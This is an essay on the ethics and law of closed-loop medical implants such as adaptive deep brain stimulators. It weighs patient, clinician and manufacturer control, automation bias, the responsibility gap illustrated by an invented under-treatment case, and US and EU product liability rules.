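Medical ethicists call an implant of this kind a "supplemented body part". On this view, a patient's right to a working implant differs from ownership because she cannot sell that right, just as she cannot sell her right to vote. While the implant works, researchers may not reclaim it at the end of a trial, and others may switch it off only for reasons that would justify the same interference with an organ. The right ends when the implant stops working or a surgeon removes it. A hospital may then own the device, examine it or pass it on to another patient.

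The third step is doubtful for several of the devices discussed here. It applies well to a pump that does the work of a failing heart, which patients commonly feel belongs to them. They more often regard a defibrillator (ICD) as foreign. A brain stimulator is somewhere in between, because it restores movement that a healthy brain would produce but does not replace the cells that Parkinson's has destroyed. On this view, the patient's perception is relevant but not decisive, because otherwise a smartphone could count as a body part if its owner felt that it was one.

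Even where all four steps of the argument hold, they give the patient less control than they seem to. A person does not set her own heart's rhythm, and her right to her heart is mainly a right that other people leave it alone. The argument therefore supports giving her a veto over changing the implant's software or stopping the device. It also gives some support to letting her see the data, because they are information about her body. It does not show that she should adjust the dose or set its limits, so it would not have supported the small adjustments Stecher wanted.

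### Effects the sensor cannot measure

A better argument for Stecher is that patients have information the controller lacks. Stimulation has effects that matter to patients but do not show up in the signal the controller follows. Patients notice many of these effects, often when no clinician is present. Whoever decides on treatment should use the relevant information available, which includes the patient's report. In Stecher's case, the controller kept the current low while his speech and walking deteriorated.

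The gap can be wider when the implant treats a psychiatric illness. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) reports an interview with a researcher who imagined a device for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) with a controller that watches for hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood. The patient has a wonderful weekend at a family wedding. Anyone there could explain her good mood, but the sensor records only her brain activity, and the controller misclassifies her happiness as hypomania. It changes the stimulation, and she becomes depressed again or her OCD symptoms return.

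Better sensors could weaken this argument. Stecher wants adaptive systems to use wearable devices that track tremor, gait, balance and involuntary movement. Researchers have combined adaptive DBS with wristwatches and finger sensors, and *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming*, a 2025 review, describes the combination as safe and effective. A wearable sensor might have detected Stecher's shuffling before he fell. Clinicians would still need the patient to tell them, for example, whether a tingling sensation is bearable or a slight tremor bothers her, but they would depend less on her for facts about her movement.

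Some people who received DBS for psychiatric illness have said that their relatives often noticed changes in their symptoms before they did. *Beyond the Numbers*, a 2026 study of DBS for OCD, recommends that psychiatrists rely on clinical observation as well as the patient's account, and let family and friends attend programming sessions. It warns that patients may misjudge their progress because they are struggling to adapt to life without the illness. These are good reasons to consult other people too, but not to stop listening to the patient.

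This argument chiefly supports letting patients report effects to somebody who can act on them. It also supports letting patients adjust the dose within limits when nobody else can act in time, as when a patient keeps falling and has to wait for an appointment. Seeing the data helps too, because a patient who can check what the stimulator was doing when her speech slurred can give a more useful report. The argument does not support letting patients set the limits, because a patient can feel that the current is affecting her speech without knowing how much current would be dangerous.

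### Choosing between steady hands and clear speech

Brown, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Personal Responsibility in the Age of User-Controlled Neuroprosthetics*, describe a hypothetical patient, Janet Parsons, a 64-year-old financial adviser with advanced Parkinson's disease. Stimulation steadies her hands but impairs her speech. Suppose an automatic stimulator detects tremor during an important presentation and raises the current. Janet would rather shake and be understood, but she can't make that choice.

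Her complaint would stand even if the sensor measured everything perfectly, because it concerns what the treatment is for:

1. A dose that relieves one symptom can worsen another, so no single dose is best for everything a patient cares about.
2. Medical knowledge can help predict the effects of each dose, but how they rank depends on what the patient wants to do.
3. A patient who is capable of making decisions is entitled to rank effects on her own life.
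4. She should therefore choose the goal that the controller serves.

Janet's case also shows why one choice at the clinic may not be enough. She needs steady hands when she types and clear speech when she presents, perhaps within the same hour. If the ranking is hers to make, she has a claim to change it during the day, by adjusting the dose within limits or by pausing stimulation until her presentation is over. Brown and colleagues imagine a stimulator that works automatically until sensors in Janet's brain detect a mental command, but the argument applies equally to a device with an ordinary button.

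Brown and colleagues connect the case to a dispute about how to respect a patient's autonomy. On one account, a clinician respects it by offering options, explaining them and supporting the patient's decision. A relational account adds that the patient must be able to fit the decision into her life with her family and colleagues. Janet's agreement to surgery satisfies the first account, but it is unclear whether the second is satisfied while the implant keeps interrupting her presentations.

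Patients can know what they want and still choose the wrong setting. *Lived experiences, depression, and quality of life in Korean women* reports interviews with women who received DBS for Parkinson's.

One of the Korean participants turned up her stimulation to improve her speech, but her body then moved too much and she had to go back to have the current lowered. The goal was hers to choose, but she needed a clinician to tell her which settings, if any, could achieve it. This third argument supports letting patients choose the goal and adjust settings within limits as their priorities change during the day, but it doesn't support letting them rewrite the software.

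### Seeing one's own data

Of the seven kinds of input, seeing the data carries the least direct risk, because looking at a record does not change the dose. Patients have still had to campaign for it. Hugo Campos, an American with an ICD, found that his heart recordings went to the manufacturer and his clinic, but he could not access them directly. He and other campaigners asked for an exception to the US law against breaking digital locks, and in 2015 the Librarian of Congress granted one for patients who want data from their own implants. The exception did not require manufacturers to give patients the data.

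Campos's claim draws on the first two arguments. The recordings describe his body, and he can compare them with what he was doing and feeling at the time. There is some evidence that sharing data helps. Haeusermann, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy*, found that recordings from RNS implants gave patients and clinicians a common frame of reference and vocabulary for discussing the illness.

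A patient may misread a recording or worry about a harmless irregularity. Those risks justify explaining the data to her, and perhaps letting her choose how much to see, but they are weak grounds for refusing her access if she asks. The greater danger may be that other people see the recordings. Among the researchers Muñoz and colleagues interviewed, 91% raised privacy and security, the most common concern. One wondered whether brain recordings could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. A patient who cannot see her own recordings will find it hard to judge what they might reveal about her.

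Patients' views on this are less well documented. *Patient-centered empirical research on ethically relevant psychosocial and cultural aspects* (Schulz, Harzheim and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 69 studies of people with cochlear, glaucoma and passive cardiovascular implants and found little or no data on privacy. Fifty of the studies were about cochlear implants, and the review did not cover brain stimulators or ICDs.

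### Unsafe settings, impaired judgement and the burden of deciding

Patients who control their own stimulation could harm themselves or other people. In a later episode of Janet's story, she is driving her grandchildren with the stimulation turned up, so her hands are steady but she cannot speak well. When the children misbehave, she lowers the current to scold them. She then notices debris on the road and tries to raise the current again, which takes several seconds. Her car hits the debris and then another vehicle, whose driver breaks a leg.

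The usual reply is to let patients adjust the treatment only within limits that a clinician has set. *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming* notes that many people with continuous DBS already have some freedom of this kind. Something similar could work for adaptive DBS. In the invented example from the first section, the clinician allowed the controller to move between 2.0 and 3.5 mA. She could also let the patient raise the lower limit as far as 3.0 mA. If he did this on a day when the signal kept disappearing, he would stay at 3.0 mA instead of 2.0 mA each time it was lost. He might get too much stimulation when his medication peaked, but he could lower the limit again himself, and the clinician would have approved every dose he could receive.

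This comes close to Stecher's proposal that patients should have some ability to adjust the range themselves. It would not have prevented Janet's accident, because both of her doses could have been within approved limits. The danger came from changing the dose while driving. To address this, Brown and colleagues propose training that covers both how to adjust the dose and when to leave it alone. Janet first practises in the clinic, with a display that shows her tremor and the level of stimulation, and goes home with a setting she cannot change. She gains control in daily life only after showing that she can use it competently, and she repeats the exercises whenever the clinician reprograms the device.

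Withholding control has risks too. Brown and colleagues note that if an automatic stimulator might change the dose unexpectedly, Janet may have to avoid driving, just as she would without treatment. She must also avoid situations where suddenly losing clear speech would be dangerous. An automatic implant could then leave her with fewer safe activities than she had before surgery. The size of this risk depends on how erratic the controller is, but a fair comparison should include Stecher's falls as well as Janet's accident.

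Impaired judgement is harder to deal with, since stimulation can itself reduce inhibition or alter judgement, and so may influence the patient's choice of setting. Clinicians can reverse this effect. In *On Off Discrepancies in medical decision making*, Meier and DSa (2025) argue that if a patient with a stimulator does not meet the threshold for making a decision, clinicians should switch the device from on to off, or from off to on, because the change may restore her capacity. If she is already competent, asking her in both states can reveal whether her preferences differ, and they propose five ways of cross-checking her answers when they do.

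This procedure suits lasting choices, such as the goal of treatment. It would be impractical for a small adjustment before a meeting, and some patients would find an hour without stimulation hard to bear. Conflicting answers need interpretation, since the patient isn't automatically more herself in one state than in the other. For small adjustments, the limits have to protect the patient, and they can be narrower where the risk to judgement is greater. Some researchers in Muñoz and colleagues' study would give more discretion to people with essential tremor than to people with OCD, whose electrodes may reach the brain's reward circuits. Impaired judgement weakens a patient's claim to choose more than her claim to be heard. A confused patient who says that she keeps falling still gives her clinician something to investigate.

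A third objection is that patients may not want to make these decisions. Klein and colleagues (2016) held focus groups and interviews with 15 people who had received open-loop DBS in trials for depression or OCD, and asked what they thought of closed-loop systems. According to *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2021), most would not have been comfortable with sole or primary control and wanted the clinical team to control the settings.

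Control can be optional, as it is in Janet's stimulator, which runs automatically until she intervenes. But even optional control is a burden, because once Janet can change the dose, other people may blame her for not doing so. Brown and colleagues also ask whether she would have to avoid situations in which a mere urge to speak might lower the current. Depending on the clinic is a burden too. Stecher complains of having to arrange an appointment for every small change, and some of Merner and colleagues' participants wanted control partly to save themselves the travel. Patients should be able to accept some control and hand it back later if they find it tiring.

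### Does automatic adjustment weaken a person's sense of control?

Many arguments for patient control assume that people will feel less in charge of their lives if an implant changes their treatment without their approval. Whether they do is an empirical question, separate from how much control they actually have. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a 2017 review, cites research in which users of a brain-computer interface wrongly believed they had caused an action. A person with no say over a device can also feel entirely free because it works.

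Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 people involved in trials of adaptive DBS, including neurologists, psychiatrists, engineers and trial coordinators. Thirteen (57%) raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. One expected the problem to be worse in psychiatry, because patients may regard a tremor as a fault in the body but see mood or anxiety as part of who they are. Others were less worried. One said that patients trusted the researchers who controlled the device, and another said that patients in these trials could switch to conventional stimulation at any time.

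The 57% is the share of researchers who raised the subject, and the interviewers had asked them directly about automatic adjustment. It does not show how many patients feel a loss of control. Muñoz and colleagues also note that some interviewees did not clearly separate autonomy from the sense of autonomy.

Merner and colleagues approached 59 people with Parkinson's who were about to receive open-loop DBS, and 52 agreed to take part. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how much they wanted to control the stimulator's settings and how much control they had over their lives. They did so before surgery and again three and six months afterwards, when 47 and then 45 people remained. Their sense of control over their lives rose, but their desire to control the stimulator fell, although the researchers had expected both to rise.

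The interviews showed the same shift. Before surgery, 19 of the 39 people with complete recordings gave reasons for wanting primary control, but only 12 did at six months. The number who gave reasons for wanting no control, beyond switching the device on and off, rose from 21 to 30. Many people gave reasons for more than one preference. Of those who gave reasons for wanting no control, some trusted the team's expertise, some feared harming themselves or breaking the device, and others saw no need to interfere with something that was working.

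People whose sense of control over life rose more tended to show a larger fall in their desire to control the device, but the correlation was modest (-0.31). Neither change correlated with improvement in their movement. The study undermines the assumption that people need to control a stimulator to feel in control of their lives. It provides less evidence about automatic adjustment, because these stimulators delivered constant treatment. Six months may also be too early to capture the views of people whose treatment has stopped working well, and Stecher wanted control most when his device was failing.

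The study by Haeusermann and colleagues comes closer, because RNS adjusts its treatment automatically. They observed clinic visits at one academic medical centre and interviewed 12 patients with epilepsy and their caregivers. Participants generally did not attribute changes in personality or self-perception to the implant. This counts against the more dramatic predictions about closed-loop devices, though so small a sample from one centre cannot rule out rarer effects. The study also focused more on the self than on control, and its results may not apply to people with Parkinson's.

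People can feel alienated even when their implant does not adjust itself automatically. Richter quotes patients with Parkinson's who said after deep brain stimulation that they felt like "a robot" or "an electric doll". *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a 2025 review, found reports of powerlessness and of feeling like a machine, but also of greater capacity and a sense of liberty.

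None of the groups that Klein, Merner or Haeusermann and their colleagues studied was using adaptive DBS, so their results do not show that automatic adjustment generally weakens people's sense of control, or how it affects the people now receiving adaptive DBS. Interviews to find out would also need to include people who, like Stecher, gave it up. The three arguments for patient control do not depend on the answer. Janet, for example, has a claim to choose between tremor and slurred speech even if she feels fully in control.

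### Gilbert and Goering on agency

The philosopher Frédéric Gilbert has worried about implants that predict events in the brain. A device that warns of a seizure gives a person time to lie down or take medication. But Gilbert worries that she may come to rely on the warnings and trust her own judgement less, or that a device which acts on its predictions will leave her nothing to decide. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert and colleagues studied people in the first human trial of an implant that predicted seizures. They caution that it is unclear how far findings from open-loop DBS apply to closed-loop devices, and that precise control over neural circuits may affect a patient's sense of control in unknown ways. Merner and colleagues summarise the study's results from six patients, some of whom felt more in control with the device and some less.

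Goering, Klein and colleagues, in *Staying in the Loop* (2017), share the concern that closed-loop DBS could take a person out of the loop, especially in psychiatry, where conscious control seems central to agency. But they start from a relational view, on which people never act entirely alone. A friend who points out that someone is becoming agitated, or a partner who helps them keep to a plan, can make that person's actions more their own. Goering and colleagues suggest that a neural device could support agency in a similar way.

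This view fits illnesses that take away a patient's control. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* argues that severe depression undermines autonomy and that DBS is more likely to restore it than to damage it, though it acknowledges a lack of empirical studies. A device that relieves the illness may therefore increase the patient's control overall, even if the patient never adjusts the settings.

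Merner and colleagues' interviews partly test the relational view, because participants also talked about relying on other people, medication and the stimulator. Before surgery, 15 of the 39 described ways such reliance reduced their control over their lives, and eight described ways it increased it. At six months the numbers were 14 and five. Dependence on others can support agency, as Goering and colleagues say, but more people in this group described reliance as reducing their control than as increasing it.

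How a friend or a device responds to the person it supports may matter a great deal. When a friend says "you seem agitated," the person can reply that there is good reason to be, but a controller that silently changes the current gives them no chance to respond. Brown's *Can I Trust the Device in My Head?* borrows a demanding standard from the philosophy of trust, which calls for an enduring commitment to treat the other person with moral respect. A controller cannot make that commitment, but its designers and clinicians can, and one way to keep it is to build in a chance for the patient to reply.

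One of the researchers in Muñoz and colleagues' study suggested that the device could alert the patient that it had detected involuntary movement and was about to reduce the stimulation, and the patient could refuse. She would have time to answer in the slower mode of Medtronic's stimulator, but the faster mode changes the current in a fraction of a second, so she would have to give her instructions in advance.

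## The clinician's authority, and who answers for harm

Patients who cannot safely manage their own stimulation, or do not want to, rely on the clinician who programs the implant. Clinicians have a claim to influence the device because they have expertise, owe the patient a duty of care, and can consider the whole patient, while the controller follows one signal.

Clinicians' expertise mainly justifies letting them set the treatment limits. A neurologist knows roughly how much current is risky, which a patient could find out only by trying it. But experts can share a mistake, as the MADIT-RIT trial showed with conventional defibrillator (ICD) settings. AbuBaha and colleagues conclude that automation harms patients when its rules are not cautious enough. Clinicians' authority over the limits is therefore justified only as far as the evidence supports the settings they choose.

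One reason for clinicians to see and interpret the device's data is that they may know of a cause for a symptom that the controller's signal doesn't show. Suppose a woman with adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) starts taking lithium for a mood disorder and soon shakes more. The controller has no information about the prescription, but her clinician knows that lithium can cause tremor and may change the drug and leave the stimulator alone.

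A clinician's duty of care includes more than choosing a device's settings. Dinallo (2021), in *AMA Code of Medical Ethics’ Opinions Related to Implantable Devices*, notes that fewer than 1% of devices entering the US market have undergone the two clinical trials required for drugs. Under the American Medical Association's code, physicians should tell patients about the limitations, risks and uncertainties of monitoring devices, support safety research and press for appropriate oversight. A clinician who learns that a device is failing can hardly fulfil these duties if she cannot stop it or report the fault.

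*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) argues that doctors' discretion is legitimate only while it serves patients better than the alternatives, whereas patients may decide against good reasons because their lives are their own. If a controller treats patients better than manual adjustment does, clinicians should therefore use it. The essay is about software that advises doctors, who need enough information about it, the skill to weigh its output, and the freedom to depart from its advice in justified cases. An implant acts before clinicians can object, so they need all three when they program the device and again when they review it.

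### What limits the clinician's control

Clinicians see their patients briefly and infrequently, so they can miss problems. In the STROKESTOP study of 7,173 people aged 75 or 76, which AbuBaha and colleagues cite, a single heart recording revealed previously unknown atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 0.5% of participants. Repeated recordings over two weeks revealed it in 3.0%. A neurologist who watches a patient walk down a corridor every three months can miss problems in the same way. An implant can record some of what she misses, but only in the signal it measures.

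Reviewing those recordings takes time. *New Ethical and Clinical Challenges in "Closed-Loop" Neuromodulation* (2021) presents cases from one centre that treats epilepsy with responsive neurostimulation (RNS). It discusses the burdens on clinicians and the mismatches that sometimes occur between the recordings and patients' symptoms. Somebody has to find out why they differ, and an ordinary appointment may be too short for that. Adaptive DBS also takes time to set up, and the ADAPT-PD trial allowed up to two months of adjustment, which a busy clinic may struggle to offer.

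Clinicians can read an implant's settings but usually not the manufacturer's code. This seldom matters when the device follows a threshold rule, but it would matter if the device used a learning controller.

Many clinics also ask the manufacturer's representatives to help program the implants. A representative may know the device better than anyone else in the room, which can benefit patients. But the representative works for the company that sold the implant, and so has a conflict of interest when the question is whether the implant is at fault. A clinician who needs the representative to interpret the records cannot independently check that interpretation.

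### Setting limits and getting a fault repaired

A clinician can protect one patient by changing the limits, but this does not change the controller itself. Suppose a neurologist notices that heartbeat interference keeps raising a patient's dose. She can lower the upper limit, choose another frequency band or return the patient to continuous stimulation. A patient at another hospital will have the same problem until the manufacturer changes the software.

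To get the software changed, the neurologist needs to report the fault to somebody who must investigate it, and to get an answer. She also needs to find out whether other clinics have seen the same fault. The medical association's code obliges her to press for oversight but gives her no power to obtain a repair. She needs good records, not the authority to rewrite the software herself, which few clinicians would want. AbuBaha and colleagues call for a clinician override, a complete log of the device's states, and a readable account of when and why the device acted. An engineer can use such a log to reproduce the fault instead of relying on the clinician's word that a patient seems worse.

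### Trusting automation too much

People who supervise automatic systems make several typical errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence, including one's own judgement, points the other way. Complacency means checking a system less carefully because it is usually right. Someone who loses situational awareness no longer knows what the system is doing and cannot take over in time. Skill degradation means losing an ability through lack of practice.

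Doctors are prone to automation bias even in their own specialty. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from artificial intelligence. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%, so experience protected them only partly.

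Some evidence also suggests that using AI can erode doctors' skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced software for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

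Neither study involved implants. A radiologist sees a suggestion and then decides, but a neurologist does not approve each change of current. Automation bias is more likely to affect her at the check-up, when a tidy graph of a well-controlled signal may lead her to discount a patient who says he is walking badly. The graph may also make her complacent, particularly if the last ten check-ups found nothing wrong.

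Loss of skill may be less of a threat for now, because clinicians still find the limits of adaptive DBS by hand. It would become more likely if future devices set themselves up. A clinic might then discover that nobody could program a stimulator manually when a patient needed it.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

If a clinician cannot follow what an implant does, it may seem unfair to blame her when it harms a patient. The philosopher Andreas Matthias generalised this worry to everyone who makes or uses a learning machine. His argument, which Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, illustrates with lifts, robots and a Mars vehicle, runs as follows:

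1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose a different action.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The operator is responsible if the machine works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rule in response to its surroundings, and it learns partly by making mistakes. Its manufacturer cannot predict or prevent each mistake.
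4. The operator often cannot supervise the machine, because it has more information than she does or works too fast.
5. Some harms therefore occur over which nobody had enough control, and holding anyone responsible for them would be unjust.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own program since installation. Matthias adds that society cannot give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, so the responsibility gap will widen.

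The argument does not apply to today's implants, because an engineer can trace even a mistaken ICD shock to a rule somebody wrote and a setting somebody chose. It would matter if manufacturers began selling highly autonomous learning controllers.

### An invented case: eight months of under-treatment

Martin, a retired postman with Parkinson's disease, receives an adaptive stimulator with a learning controller. Its designers set the controller to keep the beta signal low with as little current as possible, which should reduce side effects and save the battery. Every few days, it lowers the dose slightly and keeps the lower dose only if the signal stays low.

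Martin's clinician sets the limits at 2.0 and 3.5 mA and turns the learning function on. The current averages 3.0 mA at first, then falls by about 0.1 mA a month. Martin's beta signal stays low even as his walking gets worse, because in his case the signal does not reflect how well he walks. He and his wife assume that the disease is progressing. After eight months, when the current averages 2.2 mA, he falls in his kitchen and breaks his wrist. Every dose was within the limits, so the device never sent an alert.

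| Person or company | What they knew | What they did not know | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | The controller would keep trying lower doses, and the beta signal does not reflect every symptom | Which patients would get worse | How far the dose could fall before a clinician had to confirm it |
| Manufacturer | The average current had fallen by a fifth or more in 40 of 2,000 patients | Whether those 40 were walking worse, because nobody had asked | Alerts, warnings to clinics and the software |
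| Clinician | At the four-month check, the current had fallen to 2.6 mA and the signal looked good | Why the controller preferred the lower dose | The lower limit and the learning function; she could also have tested his walking at the old dose |
| Martin | He was walking more slowly | His dose was falling | He could have called the clinic, or paused adaptive control and returned to a fixed 3.0 mA |

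Martin has the least to answer for. He had a pause button but no reason to think the dose was the problem. Kellmeyer and colleagues hold that a patient who is out of the loop bears some responsibility for consenting to the implant but not for a particular failure. Martin would bear more responsibility if the device had shown him that his dose was falling and he had ignored this.

How much the clinician is at fault depends on what the manufacturer told her. She saw a falling dose and a good signal and took both as signs of success, which is what automation bias would look like in a clinic. If the training materials had warned her that the signal can miss problems with walking, she should have watched Martin walk. If they had described a falling dose as the purpose of the device, much of the fault lies with the people who wrote them.

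Although nobody could have predicted that Martin would be receiving 2.2 mA in the eighth month, the designers could have predicted that some patients would end up with too little current, because they had built a controller that saved current and followed an incomplete signal. Matthias disagrees that this general knowledge is enough to make them responsible. He argues that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so does not settle who is responsible for one.

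Matthias is right that such a figure does not make anyone blameworthy for a single error, but it does give people something to act on. A drug company cannot tell which patient will react badly to a medicine, but it can count the reactions, warn doctors and change the recommended dose. The stimulator's manufacturer had 40 falling doses in its data and did not investigate. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without properly advertising their dangers, which covers much of what went wrong for Martin.

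The claim that society has no alternative is also weak here, because Martin could have had a threshold controller or continuous stimulation. A company that offers a less predictable device when more predictable ones exist needs to show that its benefit to the patient justifies the risk.

### The people who decide how much freedom a device has

One reply to the responsibility gap is that whoever decides how much freedom a device has stays accountable for it. This argument does not require anyone to predict individual doses. Kellmeyer and colleagues call the programmer's power to make this decision "meta-autonomy". They do not fully endorse the argument and still conclude that there is an accountability gap.

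The argument works well in Martin's case. His designers allowed the controller to keep lowering the dose without asking anyone. They had time to think and knew what the signal could miss, so they meet even Matthias's conditions for being responsible for that choice. The same reasoning applies to the manufacturer, which decided to sell the device with this freedom, and to the clinician, who decided to turn on the learning function and set the lower limit at 2.0 mA. Each of them can be responsible for the freedom they granted, though the clinician could only choose among the options the others gave her.

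A case where everyone chose well is a harder test of meta-autonomy. Suppose the designers had required a clinician to confirm any fall of more than 0.3 mA, tested the controller in several hundred patients and followed them closely. The controller still harms Martin because it responds badly to a drug that did not exist when it was designed. The designers decided how much freedom the controller had, but their decision was reasonable, so blaming them would be unfair. Meta-autonomy shows who made the decision, but not that the decision was bad. Nobody would deserve blame for some harms, as is already the case with ordinary drugs and operations.

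Martin would still want somebody to explain what had happened. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that Martin would be entitled to an explanation. Kiener holds that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he would wrong the parents if he said that it had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and of the care he took.

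Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. David Shoemaker, whose view Kiener discusses, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. Even so, Kiener's account suits medicine, where patients often want an explanation whether or not anyone was negligent. It also implies that too many people are usually answerable, rather than too few. In Martin's case, the designers, the manufacturer and the clinician could each refer him to one of the others. A clinic could prevent this by naming, before the operation, one person who will take complaints about the device and get answers from the rest.

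### Who pays: US and European law

Even with an explanation, Martin still needs money for his care. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law can require someone to pay compensation without finding them morally at fault. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

American patients can seldom use this route against the makers of the highest-risk devices. In the leading case, a Medtronic balloon catheter ruptured in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, which involves a detailed review of safety and effectiveness. Riegel and his wife sued under New York law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that federal law bars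 state claims over such a device, including claims of strict liability and negligent design, if they impose requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

There is some logic to this, because a jury that demanded a different design would be asking for something the company could not provide on its own. According to Quimbee's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, a summary for law students, a manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change that would affect an approved device's safety or effectiveness. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008) left open one route, "parallel" claims, which are based on state duties that match the federal requirements. The justices declined to decide whether the Riegels had such claims.

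If Martin lived in the United States and the FDA had given his stimulator premarket approval without a limit on how far the dose could fall, he probably could not sue the manufacturer for omitting one. He might have a case if the company had departed from the approved software. He could also sue his clinician for negligence, because *Riegel* protects only manufacturers. The clinician could then face more legal risk than the company, although she had much less influence over the software.

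The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, puts more of the burden on manufacturers. It treats software as a product and requires an injured person to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not negligence. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect was caused by software, or a missing safety update, still within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates. The maker of Martin's stimulator therefore could not escape liability on the grounds that the controller learned to under-treat him after the operation. A mistake by his clinician would not reduce what the company owed him, although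 a mistake of his own might.

Martin would find it hard to prove why the controller had lowered his dose. The directive also helps here by letting a court order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and Martin shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one unless the company rebuts it. The law firm Matheson notes that the directive gives innovative medical devices as an example of such complexity. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that regulatory approval does not by itself rule out a defect, which contrasts sharply with *Riegel*.

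The nearest legal equivalent of Matthias's gap is an exemption for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. The exemption would not protect the company in the original case, because its data contained 40 falling doses, but it might in the version with the new drug. Countries have some freedom to remove the exemption, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to do without it. The European Union also allows countries to compensate injured people through special schemes when nobody is liable. Matthias similarly observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the costs through taxes and insurance.

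The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected by a day in May. The 1985 directive still covers older products, so most people who already have an implant remain under the old rules. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years. It is less clear which rules apply when an older implant receives new software. Because software is now a product in its own right, a patient could argue that the new rules cover the update, but the company could reply that the implant predates them.

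National governments have been slow to put the directive into law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. On 4 December, with five days left, Matheson reported that Ireland had still not published a draft, although the responsible department had indicated that it would be on time.

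National law, not the directive, covers claims that a clinician was careless. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims over harm from artificial intelligence easier to bring, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss renewed calls for a replacement. In late October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

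## When a person should be able to overrule the device

In 2016, Kellmeyer and colleagues wrote that criteria for when a person should be able to override a medical device, and when a device should override a person, "remain to be developed". Richter quoted the sentence ten years later as still true and added a rule of thumb. Under this rule, the device should act by itself when a decision is too urgent for the patient to gather information, especially if somebody's safety is at stake. The patient should be able to override it once she has enough information and understands the consequences.

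This rule works for the easy cases. It is less helpful when a patient has plenty of time and information, but her illness or the stimulation may be affecting what she wants.

### Meaningful human control

The best-known theory of control over autonomous machines comes from the debate about weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted people to keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They intended these conditions to apply to civilian machines as well.

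A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, and would behave differently if these were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work, but it was responding to the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. In the invented case of Martin, adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) failed similarly because the controller responded to his beta signal and not to how badly he was walking.

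The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system properly understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. With an implant, the relevant choice may also be one that an engineer or a clinician made months earlier.

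Neither condition requires anyone to approve each act. A device can respond to the right reasons while the patient is asleep, and its behaviour can be traceable to a decision made before the operation. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* makes the same point about cars. On this theory, control depends mainly on whether the system's behaviour fits the reasons and goals of the people who control it, and less on whether they operate it directly. Requiring approval may not even give a person meaningful control, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little.

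Some writers on autonomous weapons want a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. This demand is reasonable when every attack is a separate decision to kill. An implant's adjustments are small parts of one treatment that the patient has already accepted, so she has less reason to want a say in each one.

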